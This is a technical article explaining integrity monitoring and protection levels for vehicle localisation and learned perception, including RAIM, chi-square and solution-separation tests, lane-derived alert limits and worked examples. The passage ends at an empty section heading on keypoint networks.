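# Statistical error bounds and safety guarantees for learned perception in automated vehicles

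## What a bound on perception error promises

An automated vehicle steers using estimates of its position in the lane, its heading and the positions of other road users. Neural networks now produce many of these estimates, and every estimate has some error. A safety bound is a limit on that error, recalculated as the vehicle moves. The true error has only a small, stated probability of exceeding the bound without a warning. The idea comes from aviation, where satellite navigation receivers have calculated such bounds for decades.

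Suppose a car 2.1 m wide is driving on a residential street with lanes 3 m wide. Its localisation system places it in the centre of the lane, but it is half a metre further left because a camera network has misidentified a sealed crack in the asphalt as the lane line. The steering holds the car on this wrong course, with its left side just over the real line. The network's stated uncertainty is small, and no warning comes on. The car cannot measure its error without its true position, and if it had that, it would not need the estimate.

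### What the networks output

A learned component is a part of the perception or localisation system whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. Some of these networks directly output a pose, the position and orientation of the vehicle or camera. Others output keypoints, the pixel locations of landmarks whose real coordinates are known, and a geometric calculation then gives the pose. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) uses a keypoint network for aircraft that land by camera. For each keypoint, such as a runway corner, the network outputs a mean pixel location and a variance. A solver then searches for the pose at which the known corners would appear closest to the predicted pixels, giving less weight to keypoints with a large variance. The same method suits a car that matches lane markings, signs or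 poles to a surveyed map, although a road seldom has one well-marked object that stays in view the whole time.

An object detector outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1 for each object it detects. A box can be half a metre out of place, and a bound in metres makes sense for that kind of error. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no position error to bound.

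### Accuracy, stated uncertainty and a safety bound

Accuracy describes how a system usually performs. Engineers measure it against a trusted reference, commonly as the error that 95% of estimates stay below. The European Space Agency's satellite navigation encyclopedia describes accuracy as a global characteristic of a system and integrity as a criterion for deciding, in real time, whether to use it. The uncertainty that a network outputs with each image differs from both. It estimates the errors to expect at that moment, and the estimate may be wrong.

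*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses hypothetical cases to show that accuracy, safety and correctly stated uncertainty do not always go together. In one case, the error grows, but the stated uncertainty grows with it and the system withdraws the position in time, so nobody relies on a dangerous position. In another, the error happens to be small and nothing has gone wrong yet, but the calculation leaves out a dependence between two sensors and so understates the uncertainty every time.

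Even an uncertainty stated in good faith can fall short of a safety bound. If lateral errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, 95% of them lie within 0.20 m, and all but one in a hundred million lie within 0.57 m (5.73 standard deviations). If one estimate in a million instead rests on a misread lane line and is off by a metre, the 95% figure barely changes, but errors beyond 0.57 m become about a hundred times as frequent as the Gaussian implies.

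The Gaussian part of this example is nominal error, the ordinary error of a working measurement. The misread line is a fault, an error that the nominal distribution does not describe. A protection level has to cover both, which is why Beyer Bruvik and colleagues distinguish it from a generic confidence interval. To derive a protection level, an engineer needs a model of the possible faults, a threshold for detecting them, and a division of the permitted risk among them.

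### When a position may be used

The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. For a car that has to stay in its lane, it is a distance of some decimetres. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and an effective warning. Integrity risk is then the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives in time. For a single component $j$ of the position, and with the timing left aside, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues write it as

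$$P\left(|\hat{x}_j - x_j^*| > \ell \ \text{ and } \ \|r\| < \tau\right)$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the estimate, $x_j^*$ the true value and $\ell$ the alert limit. The residual $r$ is the disagreement that remains between the measurements and the best estimate fitted to them, and $\tau$ is the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The formula needs both conditions at once, a large error and measurements that agree well enough to pass.

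The time to alert depends heavily on the operation. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which supplies aircraft in the United States with corrections to GPS, warns users within about six seconds of a failure, according to GPS World's *Integrity for safe navigation provided by GNSS service*. A car at 130 km/h covers more than 200 m in that time. For locating vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a required time to alert of one second, with an alert limit of 0.4 m.

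A running system has no access to $x_j^*$, so it calculates a protection level instead and compares that with the alert limit. In satellite navigation, the usual method is RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring), which uses the disagreement among redundant measurements. The system may be used when the protection level is below the alert limit, and availability is the share of time when this is true. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) reverses the comparison in one sentence on availability, but its diagrams show it correctly.

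A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong. Lowering $\tau$ catches more faults but produces more false alarms. An over-cautious protection level also makes the position unavailable more often, even when the fault detector raises no alarm. When this happens in an aircraft, the crew can turn to other instruments or abandon the approach. A driverless car in traffic still has to act while its position is unavailable, so Reid and colleagues ask that localisation always be available in autonomous mode.

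A protection level can be valid even when it is large. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), on satellite and inertial positioning among tall buildings, therefore separates validity from availability. A valid level at or above the alert limit still bounds the error, but the operation is not permitted to rely on it. A small reported value, meanwhile, is not necessarily a protection level. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on camera-based positioning in road tunnels, calls its quantity a "candidate" bound until tests have established how often it contains the error, how often the system falsely reports safety, and how quickly it warns.

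### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check a protection level by driving with a reference system that supplies the true position, and then plotting every estimate as a point on the Stanford diagram. The horizontal axis gives the true error and the vertical axis the protection level. On the diagonal the two are equal, so points above it are estimates whose bound held. Two further lines, one on each axis, mark the alert limit. With an alert limit of 0.33 m, the regions look like this:

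| True error | Protection level | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.25 m | Available, and the bound holds |
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Misleading: the bound fails, but the error is still tolerable |
| **0.50 m** | **0.25 m** | **Hazardously misleading: the error is intolerable and the system remains in use** |
| 0.10 m | 0.60 m | Unavailable, although the position was good |
| 0.50 m | 0.60 m | Unavailable, and rightly so |
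| 0.70 m | 0.60 m | Unavailable; the bound fails, but nobody is relying on it |

The car on the residential street belongs in the third row, the dangerous region at the lower right of the diagram. ESA calls a point "hazardously misleading" only if the error exceeds both the protection level and the alert limit. A National Academies account of certifying WAAS applies "hazardously" to any true error larger than the protection level, a stricter test that also includes the second row. Published failure counts are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

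### From lane width to alert limit

On a straight road, the alert limit follows from the widths of the lane and the vehicle. A standard US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide, and the widest vehicle in the passenger class is 2.1 m wide. That leaves 1.5 m, or 0.75 m on either side of a centred car.

Curves take some of this away, because a rectangular vehicle fits less well into a bent lane. Reid and colleagues, then at Ford, drew a box of width $x$ and length $y$ around the vehicle, large enough to contain its position errors. In a lane of width $w$ on a curve of radius $R$, the widest box that fits touches the inner edge of the lane with the middle of one side and the outer edge with two corners. The inner edge has the radius $R_{\text{in}} = R - w/2$ and the outer edge $R_{\text{out}} = R + w/2$, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives

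$$x = \sqrt{R_{\text{out}}^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^2} - R_{\text{in}}$$

and, for a vehicle of width $w_v$ and length $l_v$, the limits are

$$\text{lateral} = \frac{x - w_v}{2}, \qquad \text{longitudinal} = \frac{y - l_v}{2}.$$

A longer box has to be narrower, so raising the longitudinal limit lowers the lateral one. For freeways, the paper sets the longitudinal limit at 1.5 m, which is accurate enough to find an exit ramp. For a vehicle 5.8 m long on a curve with a radius of 150 m, this leaves 0.72 m on each side. For local streets, the paper sets the two limits equal, on the grounds that a car in a right-angle turn needs the same accuracy in both directions. A 3 m lane with a radius of 20 m then allows 0.33 m, compared with 0.45 m for a straight lane of the same width.

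Orientation errors use up part of the limit too, since a small error in heading swings the ends of the car sideways. The paper's rule of thumb is that the lateral error plus the vehicle's length times the angular error, in radians, must stay within the lateral limit. An allowance of 1.5 degrees costs a 5.8 m vehicle 0.15 m and leaves 0.57 m for position. The full requirements for the largest passenger vehicles are these:

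| | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral limit, all errors together | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
| Lateral limit, position alone | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Longitudinal limit, position alone | 1.40 m | 0.29 m |
| Vertical limit, position alone | 1.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Orientation limit | 1.5° | 0.5° |
| Lateral accuracy (95%) | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Permitted failures | 10⁻⁹ per mile | 10⁻⁹ per mile |

Half a metre of error would be acceptable on a freeway but not on a local street. The vertical limits are based on a third of the 4.4 m clearance between road decks, so that a car can determine which deck of a stacked interchange it is on. The 95% figures are scaled down from the limits by assuming that errors are Gaussian, and the authors warn that real errors may not be.

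The paper bases its permitted failure rate on the safety record of US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2015, which it converts to a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. It assumes one fatal crash per hundred failures, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. It allots half of these to the mechanical vehicle and half to the automated driver. Localisation receives a tenth of the driver's share because its errors carry over into planning and control. This limits localisation to 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour by the paper's conversion.

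The ratio of one in a hundred is probably the weakest step in this argument. It comes from crashes that the police recorded, whereas a "failure" here is an error beyond the alert limit, and many lane departures of a few centimetres cause no crash. The paper calls this choice conservative. The geometry, however, is optimistic, because it assumes that the steering keeps the estimated position exactly in the middle of the lane. A car that wanders 0.2 m from the centre has 0.2 m less room for localisation error.

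### Whether later work has revised the figures

The 2019 figures are still in circulation. Saleh and colleagues cite them for a mid-size car on a freeway: 0.24 m accuracy, an alert limit of 0.72 m and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. (This 0.72 m is the limit on position alone for a narrower car. That it matches the combined limit for the largest passenger vehicles is a coincidence.)

Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the scheme to cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises. They kept the same lane geometry and assumed that the driver fails to catch 40% of the system's failures. If the automation itself is as reliable as a human driver, localisation may then fail about once in 10⁶ hours, a hundred times as often as in the 2019 scheme. The error limits are nevertheless tighter, because the new paper assigns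 half of the error variance to the map, which divides each limit by $\sqrt{2}$. The earlier limits were relative to the map and ignored the map's own errors. For lane keeping, the limits are now 0.41 m on freeways and 0.21 m on local streets. This reduction does not depend on the supervising driver, and the paper applies the same two limits to a system with a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. They are more realistic for a car that depends on a map. The limits for identifying which lane the car is in are much looser, at 1.11 m and 0.89 m.

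Kusari and Saha (2023), in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, object that this approach is too restrictive. They point out that human drivers and robotaxis regularly cross a lane line to get round an obstacle, and that drifting onto a freeway shoulder matters less than drifting into an occupied lane. They propose replacing the hard limit with a penalty that begins at the lane boundary and rises with the distance $d$ beyond it, as $1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^k}$. The parameters $\lambda$ and $k$ depend on the speed limit and on which boundary the car is crossing, and further factors account for the road's curvature and the gap to traffic in the next lane.

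They are right that consequences matter, since veering onto an empty shoulder is less dangerous than veering into a truck. Their argument about crossing lines is weaker, because a car that crosses a line deliberately still needs an accurate position estimate, and the alert limit applies to the difference between its true and estimated positions, whatever path the planner has chosen. Their curvature factor also grows as the road gets straighter, even though the lane geometry leaves less room in tight bends. Above all, the penalty provides neither a probability nor a replacement distance in metres, so there is nothing to compare a protection level with. The hard limits of 2019, tightened for map error, remain the usable ones.

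### What every such bound assumes

A protection level is calculated from assumptions, and Yan and colleagues note that a system can do the calculation correctly even when it is only weakly connected to the real operation. The first assumption is that the distribution of nominal error is known, out to the far tail. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, the bound is almost six standard deviations out, where there are hardly any data to check it against. Aviation handles this with an overbound, a simple distribution, usually Gaussian, whose tails are at least as heavy as those of the real errors. This makes the protection level larger and lowers availability. *GNSS Integrity for Autonomous Driving*, a Cambridge Wireless article by a director of the receiver maker u-blox, describes far harsher conditions on roads, even for satellite signals, with an error distribution that changes from street to street and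 reflections off buildings that often produce large outliers.

The bound also needs a list of possible faults and a probability for each. According to the National Academies account, the need for this kind of threat model was the most important lesson from certifying WAAS, and the model was what was most lacking at the start. Newer satellite methods can take fault probabilities from messages that ground stations supply. Perception networks have no equivalent source for the rate at which a particular network mistakes a sealed crack for a lane line, and that rate presumably varies with the road surface, the light and the version of the network.

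Finally, the measurements have to be independent enough that one can expose a fault in another. Classical RAIM assumes that two faults never occur together, which Cambridge Wireless considers untenable on roads, where one building can reflect the signals of several satellites. Keypoints that one network extracts from one image have even more in common. If two channels fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10⁸ hours. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as low sun, they will fail together about once in 10⁶ hours.

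## From a consistency check to a protection level

A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position, because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With exactly four, some position always fits the signals perfectly, even if one satellite's clock has jumped and the position is wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver check for a fault, because five signals fit one position to within ordinary noise when all are sound, but usually do not when one is faulty. With a sixth, the receiver can identify which signal to exclude. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, give these counts for a receiver that uses one satellite system and handles one faulty satellite at a time.

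RAIM grew out of this check in the second half of the 1980s. It is called "autonomous" because the receiver checks the signals itself, without warnings from the ground. In 1986 Lee analysed two ways of testing the signals, by comparing ranges and by comparing positions. In 1988 Parkinson and Axelrad published a test based on residuals, and Brown and McBurney proposed one based on the largest separation between positions calculated from different satellites. Both kinds of test are still in use. In *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 1*, Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues (2016) explain them using three equally good measurements of a single quantity, an example that Potter and Suman used in 1977 for redundant instruments. A car with three separate sources for its position across the lane has the same geometry.

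### Three sources and one equation

Suppose the sources are a camera that detects lane markings, a lidar (laser scanner) matched to a map, and a satellite receiver. Each has a Gaussian nominal error with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Each is also faulty in one estimate out of 100,000, independently of the others. The integrity budget is 10⁻⁷ per estimate, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in one estimate out of 100,000. The budget and the fault probability are the values Joerger and Pervan use for satellite-guided aircraft approaches; for a camera or a lidar they are only placeholders.

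RAIM collects all the measurements in one linear equation:

$$z = Hx + v + f$$

The vector $x$ holds the $m$ unknowns, here only the lateral position, and $z$ holds the $n$ measurements, here three. The matrix $H$ describes how each measurement changes when the car moves. The vector $v$ is the nominal error, and the fault $f$ is zero for every sound measurement. Engineers first divide each measurement by its standard deviation, so that the components of $v$ are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. Every entry of $H$ is then 10 per metre for the three sources, because a shift of one metre is ten standard deviations. Satellite ranges and pixel positions do not depend linearly on the car's position, so for them $H$ is a linear approximation around the current estimate, and the resulting bound is only as good as that approximation.

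The least-squares estimate is $\hat{x} = H^\dagger z$, with $H^\dagger = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$. For three equally good sources it is simply their mean, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0 = 0.10/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.058$ m. The residual is

$$r = z - H\hat{x} = (I - HH^\dagger)(v + f)$$

The true position has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the car can calculate $r$ without knowing where it really is.

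### Where a fault goes

The same algebra splits any fault into two parts. The part $HH^\dagger f$ looks exactly like a real movement of the car, so least squares includes it in the position estimate. The remainder, $(I - HH^\dagger)f$, matches no change in position, so it appears in the residual. If only the camera places the car 0.90 m too far left, the mean moves 0.30 m to the left, and the three sources differ from it by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 m. If all three sources place the car 0.90 m too far left, the mean moves by 0.90 m and the residual is zero.

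Two simultaneous faults can produce the same residual as a single fault in another sensor. If the camera and the lidar are both 0.90 m too far left, the estimate moves 0.60 m to the left. The residual is then the same as if only the satellite receiver were wrong, by 0.90 m to the right, so no test of the residual can distinguish the two cases. The only reason to attribute the residual to the receiver is a prior belief that one fault is much more likely than two.

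### The chi-square test

Without a fault, the residual contains only noise. The three residuals always add up to zero, so only two of them can vary freely. In general the number is $n - m$, and the squared length of the residual follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squares of that many independent standard Gaussians:

$$\|r\|^2 \sim \chi^2_{n-m}$$

A fault makes the distribution of $\|r\|^2$ a non-central chi-square with non-centrality parameter $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda = \|(I - HH^\dagger)f\|$ is the length of the part of the fault that appears in the residual. The mean of $\|r\|^2$ rises from $n-m$ to $n-m+\lambda^2$.

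The permitted false-alarm rate determines the alarm threshold $\tau$. With two degrees of freedom, the probability that noise alone exceeds the threshold is $e^{-\tau^2/2}$, so a permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ gives $\tau = \sqrt{2\ln 10^5} \approx 4.80$. A camera that is off by 0.90 m has $\lambda \approx 7.3$, and the test misses the error about four times in a thousand. A camera that is off by 0.50 m passes the test more often than not, even though its error shifts the estimate by 0.17 m.

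### Why the faults need a list

Passing the test therefore does not bound the error. If $f$ is unrestricted, a fault that looks the same as a real movement can shift the estimate by any distance without changing the residual, so the protection level would be infinite.

RAIM avoids this by listing fault hypotheses. Each hypothesis $H_S$ assumes that the measurements in a particular set $S$ are faulty and that the rest are sound. The list limits which measurements may be wrong at the same time, but not how wrong they may be. The sound measurements also have to suffice for a position on their own, or the fault could still hide completely. The protection level is then the smallest $\ell$ for which

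$$\sum_S P(H_S)\, P\left(|\hat{x} - x^*| > \ell \ \text{ and } \ \|r\| < \tau \mid H_S\right) \le I_{\text{REQ}} - P_{\text{NM}}$$

where $x^*$ is the true position and $I_{\text{REQ}}$ the integrity budget. The sum includes the hypothesis $H_0$ that nothing is faulty. $P_{\text{NM}}$ is the probability of all the fault combinations that are not on the list. The calculation subtracts it from the budget in full, as though every such combination led to an unnoticed, intolerable error.

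For the car, the list can consist of $H_0$ and the three single faults, because the probability that two sources are faulty together is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is small compared with the budget of 10⁻⁷.

### Building the protection level

The recipe that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues adapted to aircraft cameras starts by dividing the budget. In the absence of good fault statistics, they assign half to nominal error and half to faults, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each in the car. They then divide the fault half among the hypotheses in proportion to their prior probabilities. Under this division, every hypothesis has the same permitted probability of a missed detection:

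$$P_{\text{MD}} = \frac{I_{\text{faults}}}{\sum_S P(H_S)} = \frac{5\times10^{-8}}{3\times10^{-5}} \approx 1.7\times10^{-3}$$

So the test may miss about one fault in 600. The rarer faults are to begin with, the more of them it may miss.

The next quantity is the slope, which relates the damage that a fault does to its visibility:

$$g_S = \frac{|H^\dagger f|}{\|(I - HH^\dagger)f\|}$$

The numerator is the shift in the estimate, and the denominator is the length of the fault's visible part. With several unknowns, the numerator is only the component of interest, such as the lateral shift. A fault with a steep slope moves the position estimate far but changes the residual little. For a single scalar measurement, the slope depends only on the geometry. In the car example, a fault of one standard deviation (0.10 m) moves the mean by 0.033 m and has a visible part of length $\sqrt{2/3} \approx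 0.82$, so the slope is 0.041 m.

If a hypothesis covers several measurements, their errors can combine in many directions, and the bound has to use the worst. Let the columns of a matrix $A_S$ select the suspected measurements, and let $e_j$ select the component of interest. The steepest slope is then

$$\bar{g}_S^{\,2} = e_j^\top H^\dagger A_S \left(A_S^\top (I - HH^\dagger) A_S\right)^{-1} A_S^\top H^{\dagger\top} e_j$$

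so nobody has to search through the directions.

To find the size of fault to allow for, the calculation increases $\lambda$ until the test misses the fault with a probability of exactly $P_{\text{MD}}$:

$$P\left(\chi^2_{n-m,\,\bar\lambda^2} \le \tau^2\right) = P_{\text{MD}}$$

In the car, $\bar\lambda$ is about 7.7, which is the threshold of 4.80 plus nearly three standard deviations of noise. This corresponds to an error of 0.94 m in one source, which moves the estimate by 0.31 m.

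Noise also moves the estimate, so the last step is to add a margin for it. The half of the budget that belongs to nominal error sets this margin at $k\sigma_0$, where $k$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds, in either direction, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. This gives $k = 5.45$ and a margin of 0.31 m. The complete formula is

$$PL = \left(\max_S \bar{g}_S\right)\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_0$$

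and for the car it yields about 0.63 m.

Tightening the budget a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁹, would raise the protection level only to about 0.73 m. The increase is small because the tail of a Gaussian falls off very steeply, and it holds for real errors only if the Gaussian overbounds them.

### Why the sum is a valid bound

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues describe the product $\bar{g}\bar\lambda$ as the most that the worst undetected fault can contribute. This is too strong if taken literally, because larger faults can also go undetected. The bound still holds, but the argument has to treat small and large faults separately.

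A fault whose visible part is no longer than $\bar\lambda$ moves the estimate by at most $\bar{g}\bar\lambda$, so the error can exceed the protection level only if noise also contributes more than $k\sigma_0$. The probability of this is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, whether or not an alarm sounds. A fault with a longer visible part may move the estimate by many metres, but it passes with a probability of less than 1.7 × 10⁻³, because a fault is less likely to stay below the threshold as its visible part grows.

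Given any single fault, the probability of an error beyond the protection level without an alarm is therefore at most 1.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying by the prior of 10⁻⁵ and summing over the three fault hypotheses gives 5 × 10⁻⁸. The fault-free case adds at most another 5 × 10⁻⁸, because the protection level is larger than $k\sigma_0$, so the total stays within the budget. The argument assumes nothing about the size of faults, which helps because data on the sizes of rare faults are even scarcer than data on how often they occur.

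A protection level of 0.63 m is still too large for a city street, where Reid and colleagues' lane geometry allows a position error of only 0.29 m. The formula uses the geometry and statistics of the readings but not their values, so the protection level stays at 0.63 m and the car's availability is zero.

### Solution separation

Much of the 0.63 m comes from a simplification made for convenience. The formula adds a fault large enough that the test rarely misses it to a noise error of more than five standard deviations, as if both had to happen together. Solution separation adds less unnecessary margin.

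The monitor calculates the position $\hat{x}_0$ from all the sources, then recalculates it for each hypothesis without the suspected measurements to obtain $\hat{x}_i$. For example, if the camera is faulty, the mean of the lidar and satellite receiver positions is unaffected. The error of the full estimate is the error of this clean estimate plus the separation $\Delta_i = \hat{x}_0 - \hat{x}_i$, which the car can calculate. If the separation is smaller than a threshold $T_i$, the full error can exceed $\ell$ only if the clean estimate is wrong by more than $\ell - T_i$, regardless of the size of the fault.

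For single faults, according to *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), the separation is proportional to the perturbation of the excluded measurement. In the car it is one third of the distance between the suspected source and the mean of the other two. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\Delta i} = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_0^2} = \sqrt{0.071^2 - 0.058^2} \approx 0.041 \text{ m}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the estimate from two sources. This equals the slope, because a single fault shifts the full estimate and the separation by the same distance. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) divides the false-alarm rate equally among the tests. With three tests, each threshold is 4.65 standard deviations, or 0.19 m. The protection level is then the solution of

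$$2Q\left(\frac{PL - b_0}{\sigma_0}\right) + \sum_i P(H_i)\, Q\left(\frac{PL - T_i - b_i}{\sigma_i}\right) = I_{\text{REQ}} - P_{\text{NM}}$$

where $Q$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds the given value. The terms $b_0$ and $b_i$ allow for constant biases too small to count as faults, and they are zero in the example. The fault terms have only one tail because a given fault pushes the estimate to one side. For the car, the solution is 0.38 m.

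Joerger and Pervan describe a tighter calculation that keeps the chi-square test. With a least-squares estimate and Gaussian noise, the estimate error and the residual test are statistically independent for a given fault. The probability of a large error without an alarm is therefore the probability of a large error times the probability of no alarm, both of which are easy to compute. A computer can then search for the fault size that maximizes this product. In the car, the most dangerous fault is of moderate size, about 0.72 m. It passes the test roughly one time in nine and moves the estimate by 0.24 m, so noise has to add only another 0.11 m for the error to reach the bound.

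| Calculation for the three sources | Protection level |
|---|---|
| Chi-square test, slope formula | 0.63 m |
| Solution separation | 0.38 m |
| Chi-square test, search for the worst fault | 0.35 m |
| Nominal error alone, with the whole budget | 0.31 m |

The first three rows are valid bounds under the same assumptions, while the last row ignores faults. Anyone reporting a large protection level should therefore name the formula used, because a different one can nearly halve the result. The search takes more computing time than solution separation and tightens the bound by only 3 cm here.

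All the figures exceed the city-street limit of 0.29 m, and better fault detection cannot close the gap, because nominal error alone requires 0.31 m. All the lengths scale with the standard deviation of the sources, so solution separation would meet the limit if each source had a standard deviation of about 0.075 m. The slope formula would require about 0.046 m. Adding a fourth source of the original quality would also lower the solution-separation result to 0.30 m, and a fifth would lower it to 0.25 m, provided that all five failed independently.

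### When better accuracy makes the bound worse

Suppose an engineer reduces only the camera's standard deviation, from 0.10 m to 0.03 m. Least squares then gives the camera 85% of the weight, and the standard deviation of the combined estimate falls from 0.058 m to 0.028 m. But the protection level rises, from 0.63 m to 0.65 m by the slope formula and from 0.38 m to 0.47 m by solution separation. A camera fault now shifts the estimate by 85% of the fault's size, and the lidar and the receiver are too imprecise to reveal it while it is small. The slope for a camera fault therefore grows from 0.041 m to 0.065 m.

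This is a realistic hazard for a perception system in which one network outperforms every other source. Least squares minimises the nominal error without accounting for faults. Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues cite work on other weightings that lower the integrity risk but slightly increase the nominal error. They describe the reductions in risk as promising, but say the methods need a lot of computation for real-time use.

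They also examined whether the choice of test matters. With three sources, the residual has two free directions, so one can plot it as a point on a plane. The chi-square test raises an alarm when the point lies outside a circle of radius 4.80. Solution separation raises one when the point lies outside a hexagon whose sides are 4.65 from the centre and whose corners are 5.37 away. Solution separation is therefore slightly stricter along the directions in which single faults move the point and more lenient between them.

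The better shape depends on the ratio of the alert limit to $\sigma_0$. In their numerical optimisation, the best boundary was close to a circle at a ratio of 0.3 and began to resemble the hexagon at 15. A ratio of 0.3 has no practical use, because nominal error alone would exceed the budget. For one arrangement of six GPS satellites at a ratio of 7, solution separation had 92% of the integrity risk of the chi-square test, and the optimised boundary had 91%. These reductions are minor compared with the difference between 0.38 m and 0.63 m.

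### Carrying on after an alarm

An alarm keeps the car from using a wrong position but leaves it without a usable one. The three sources together produce a fault in three out of 100,000 estimates, so real faults can trigger up to three times as many alarms as noise does. Faults become more frequent as sources are added, and Joerger and Pervan point out that the same happens when receivers use more satellites.

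After an alarm, the monitor can try to exclude the faulty measurements. It leaves out each suspected set in turn and tests whether the remaining measurements agree. If the lidar and the satellite receiver agree with each other but neither agrees with the camera, the car can drop the camera and continue. If the residual lies between the directions of two possible faults, excluding nothing may be safer.

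Exclusion also carries a risk, because the monitor may remove a fault-free source and keep the faulty one. Joerger and Pervan include in the integrity risk the probability of a dangerous error after each possible exclusion, so reducing interruptions uses some of the integrity budget. This trade is probably more worthwhile for a driverless car than for an aircraft, whose crew can abandon the approach. Exclusion also requires more redundancy, since after one exclusion the car has only two sources left, and a disagreement between them would not show which one is wrong.

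### Advanced RAIM

Advanced RAIM extends these calculations to several satellite systems at once, with the aim of guiding aircraft vertically anywhere in the world. According to Joerger and Pervan, GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou together give a receiver 25 to 35 satellites, compared with about five to ten from any one system. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2012), in *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, expected Advanced RAIM to need less investment on the ground than systems such as WAAS, and noted that most published algorithms were variants of solution separation.

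With so many satellites, simultaneous faults are no longer negligible. Advanced RAIM therefore gives each type of fault a prior probability and monitors combinations of faults. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* uses 10⁻⁵ for a single satellite and 10⁻⁴ for an entire constellation, and it monitors every pair of these faults. It treats the constellation failure, which has a common cause, as a single fault. A car could do the same for "everything derived from the camera is wrong", as long as other sources remained to detect it.

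Advanced RAIM also uses two models of nominal error. A realistic model sets the alarm thresholds, where a mistake causes only interruptions, and a more cautious one is used to calculate the protection level. In Joerger and Pervan's simulation, the standard deviation of a GPS satellite's clock and orbit error is 0.50 m in the realistic model and 0.75 m in the cautious one. The bias terms in the equation add further margin. If each of the car's three sources could have a constant offset of up to 0.05 m, the car's protection level would rise by 0.05 m.

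The calculation works on roads, but only with generous limits. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM* tested a satellite receiver combined with inertial sensors on two drives in Hong Kong, using a budget of 10⁻⁷ and a horizontal alert limit of 15 m. On a 22 km route, all 1,310 valid protection levels contained the error, and horizontal positioning was available 88% of the time. Among tall buildings, all 1,241 valid levels also contained the error, but availability fell to 21%.

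A protection level is meant to cover the position error even when a fault raises no alarm, as in one of their tests. They added 30 m to the range of one satellite and subtracted 30 m from that of another. The separation for this pair reached 97% of its threshold, so there was no alarm. The horizontal error was 9.6 m, within the protection level of 14.1 m.

A few thousand estimates cannot confirm a probability of 10⁻⁷, especially since successive errors on a drive are correlated, and the paper presents its results as consistency checks. The Inside GNSS article *Design and Evaluation of Integrity Algorithms for PPP in Kinematic Applications* reports protection levels on the order of metres in automotive tests, using solution separation with a more precise form of satellite positioning. These bounds are closer to lane level but still several times too large for a city street.

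### What a higher fault rate does

All of this rests on a fault prior of 10⁻⁵. If each of the three sources is faulty in one estimate out of 1,000 instead, two of them are faulty together with a probability of about

$$3 \times (10^{-3})^2 = 3\times10^{-6}$$

This is thirty times the whole integrity budget. If the monitor's list contains only single faults, the right-hand side of the integrity criterion is negative, so no finite protection level can satisfy it. In such a case, the Hong Kong algorithm reports its protection level as unavailable.

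A monitor that left out $P_{\text{NM}}$ would not reveal the problem, because the slope formula would return about 0.68 m, close to the earlier 0.63 m. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume the term is small and drop it from their derivation, but their algorithm does subtract it.

Adding pairs of faults to the list restores a finite bound, because at least one fault-free source remains under each hypothesis. Solution separation then gives a bound of about 0.58 m, compared with 0.38 m at the lower fault rate. The bound is larger because the car must now allow for any two of its three sources being wrong, and a single source is a much weaker reference than two. The list still omits simultaneous faults in all three sources, which have a probability of 10⁻⁹ if faults are independent.

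If the list includes only single faults, a finite bound exists only if the fault rate of each source is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, or one estimate in 5,500. To show this for a network with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 16,400 independent, fault-free images. To support the original prior of 10⁻⁵, they would need about 300,000. Consecutive frames from one drive do not count as independent, so most of these images would have to come from different places and conditions.

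## Protection levels for neural networks that locate image keypoints

Researchers at Stanford and at A³, an Airbus subsidiary in California, have applied RAIM to a neural network that finds the corners of a runway, so that an aircraft can land using a camera. They published the network and a fault test in 2025 and added the protection level in 2026. The algebra would work equally well for a car that matches surveyed landmarks, but all their evidence comes from aviation, and the numbers depend on the runway, the camera and the network.

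### From an image to a pose

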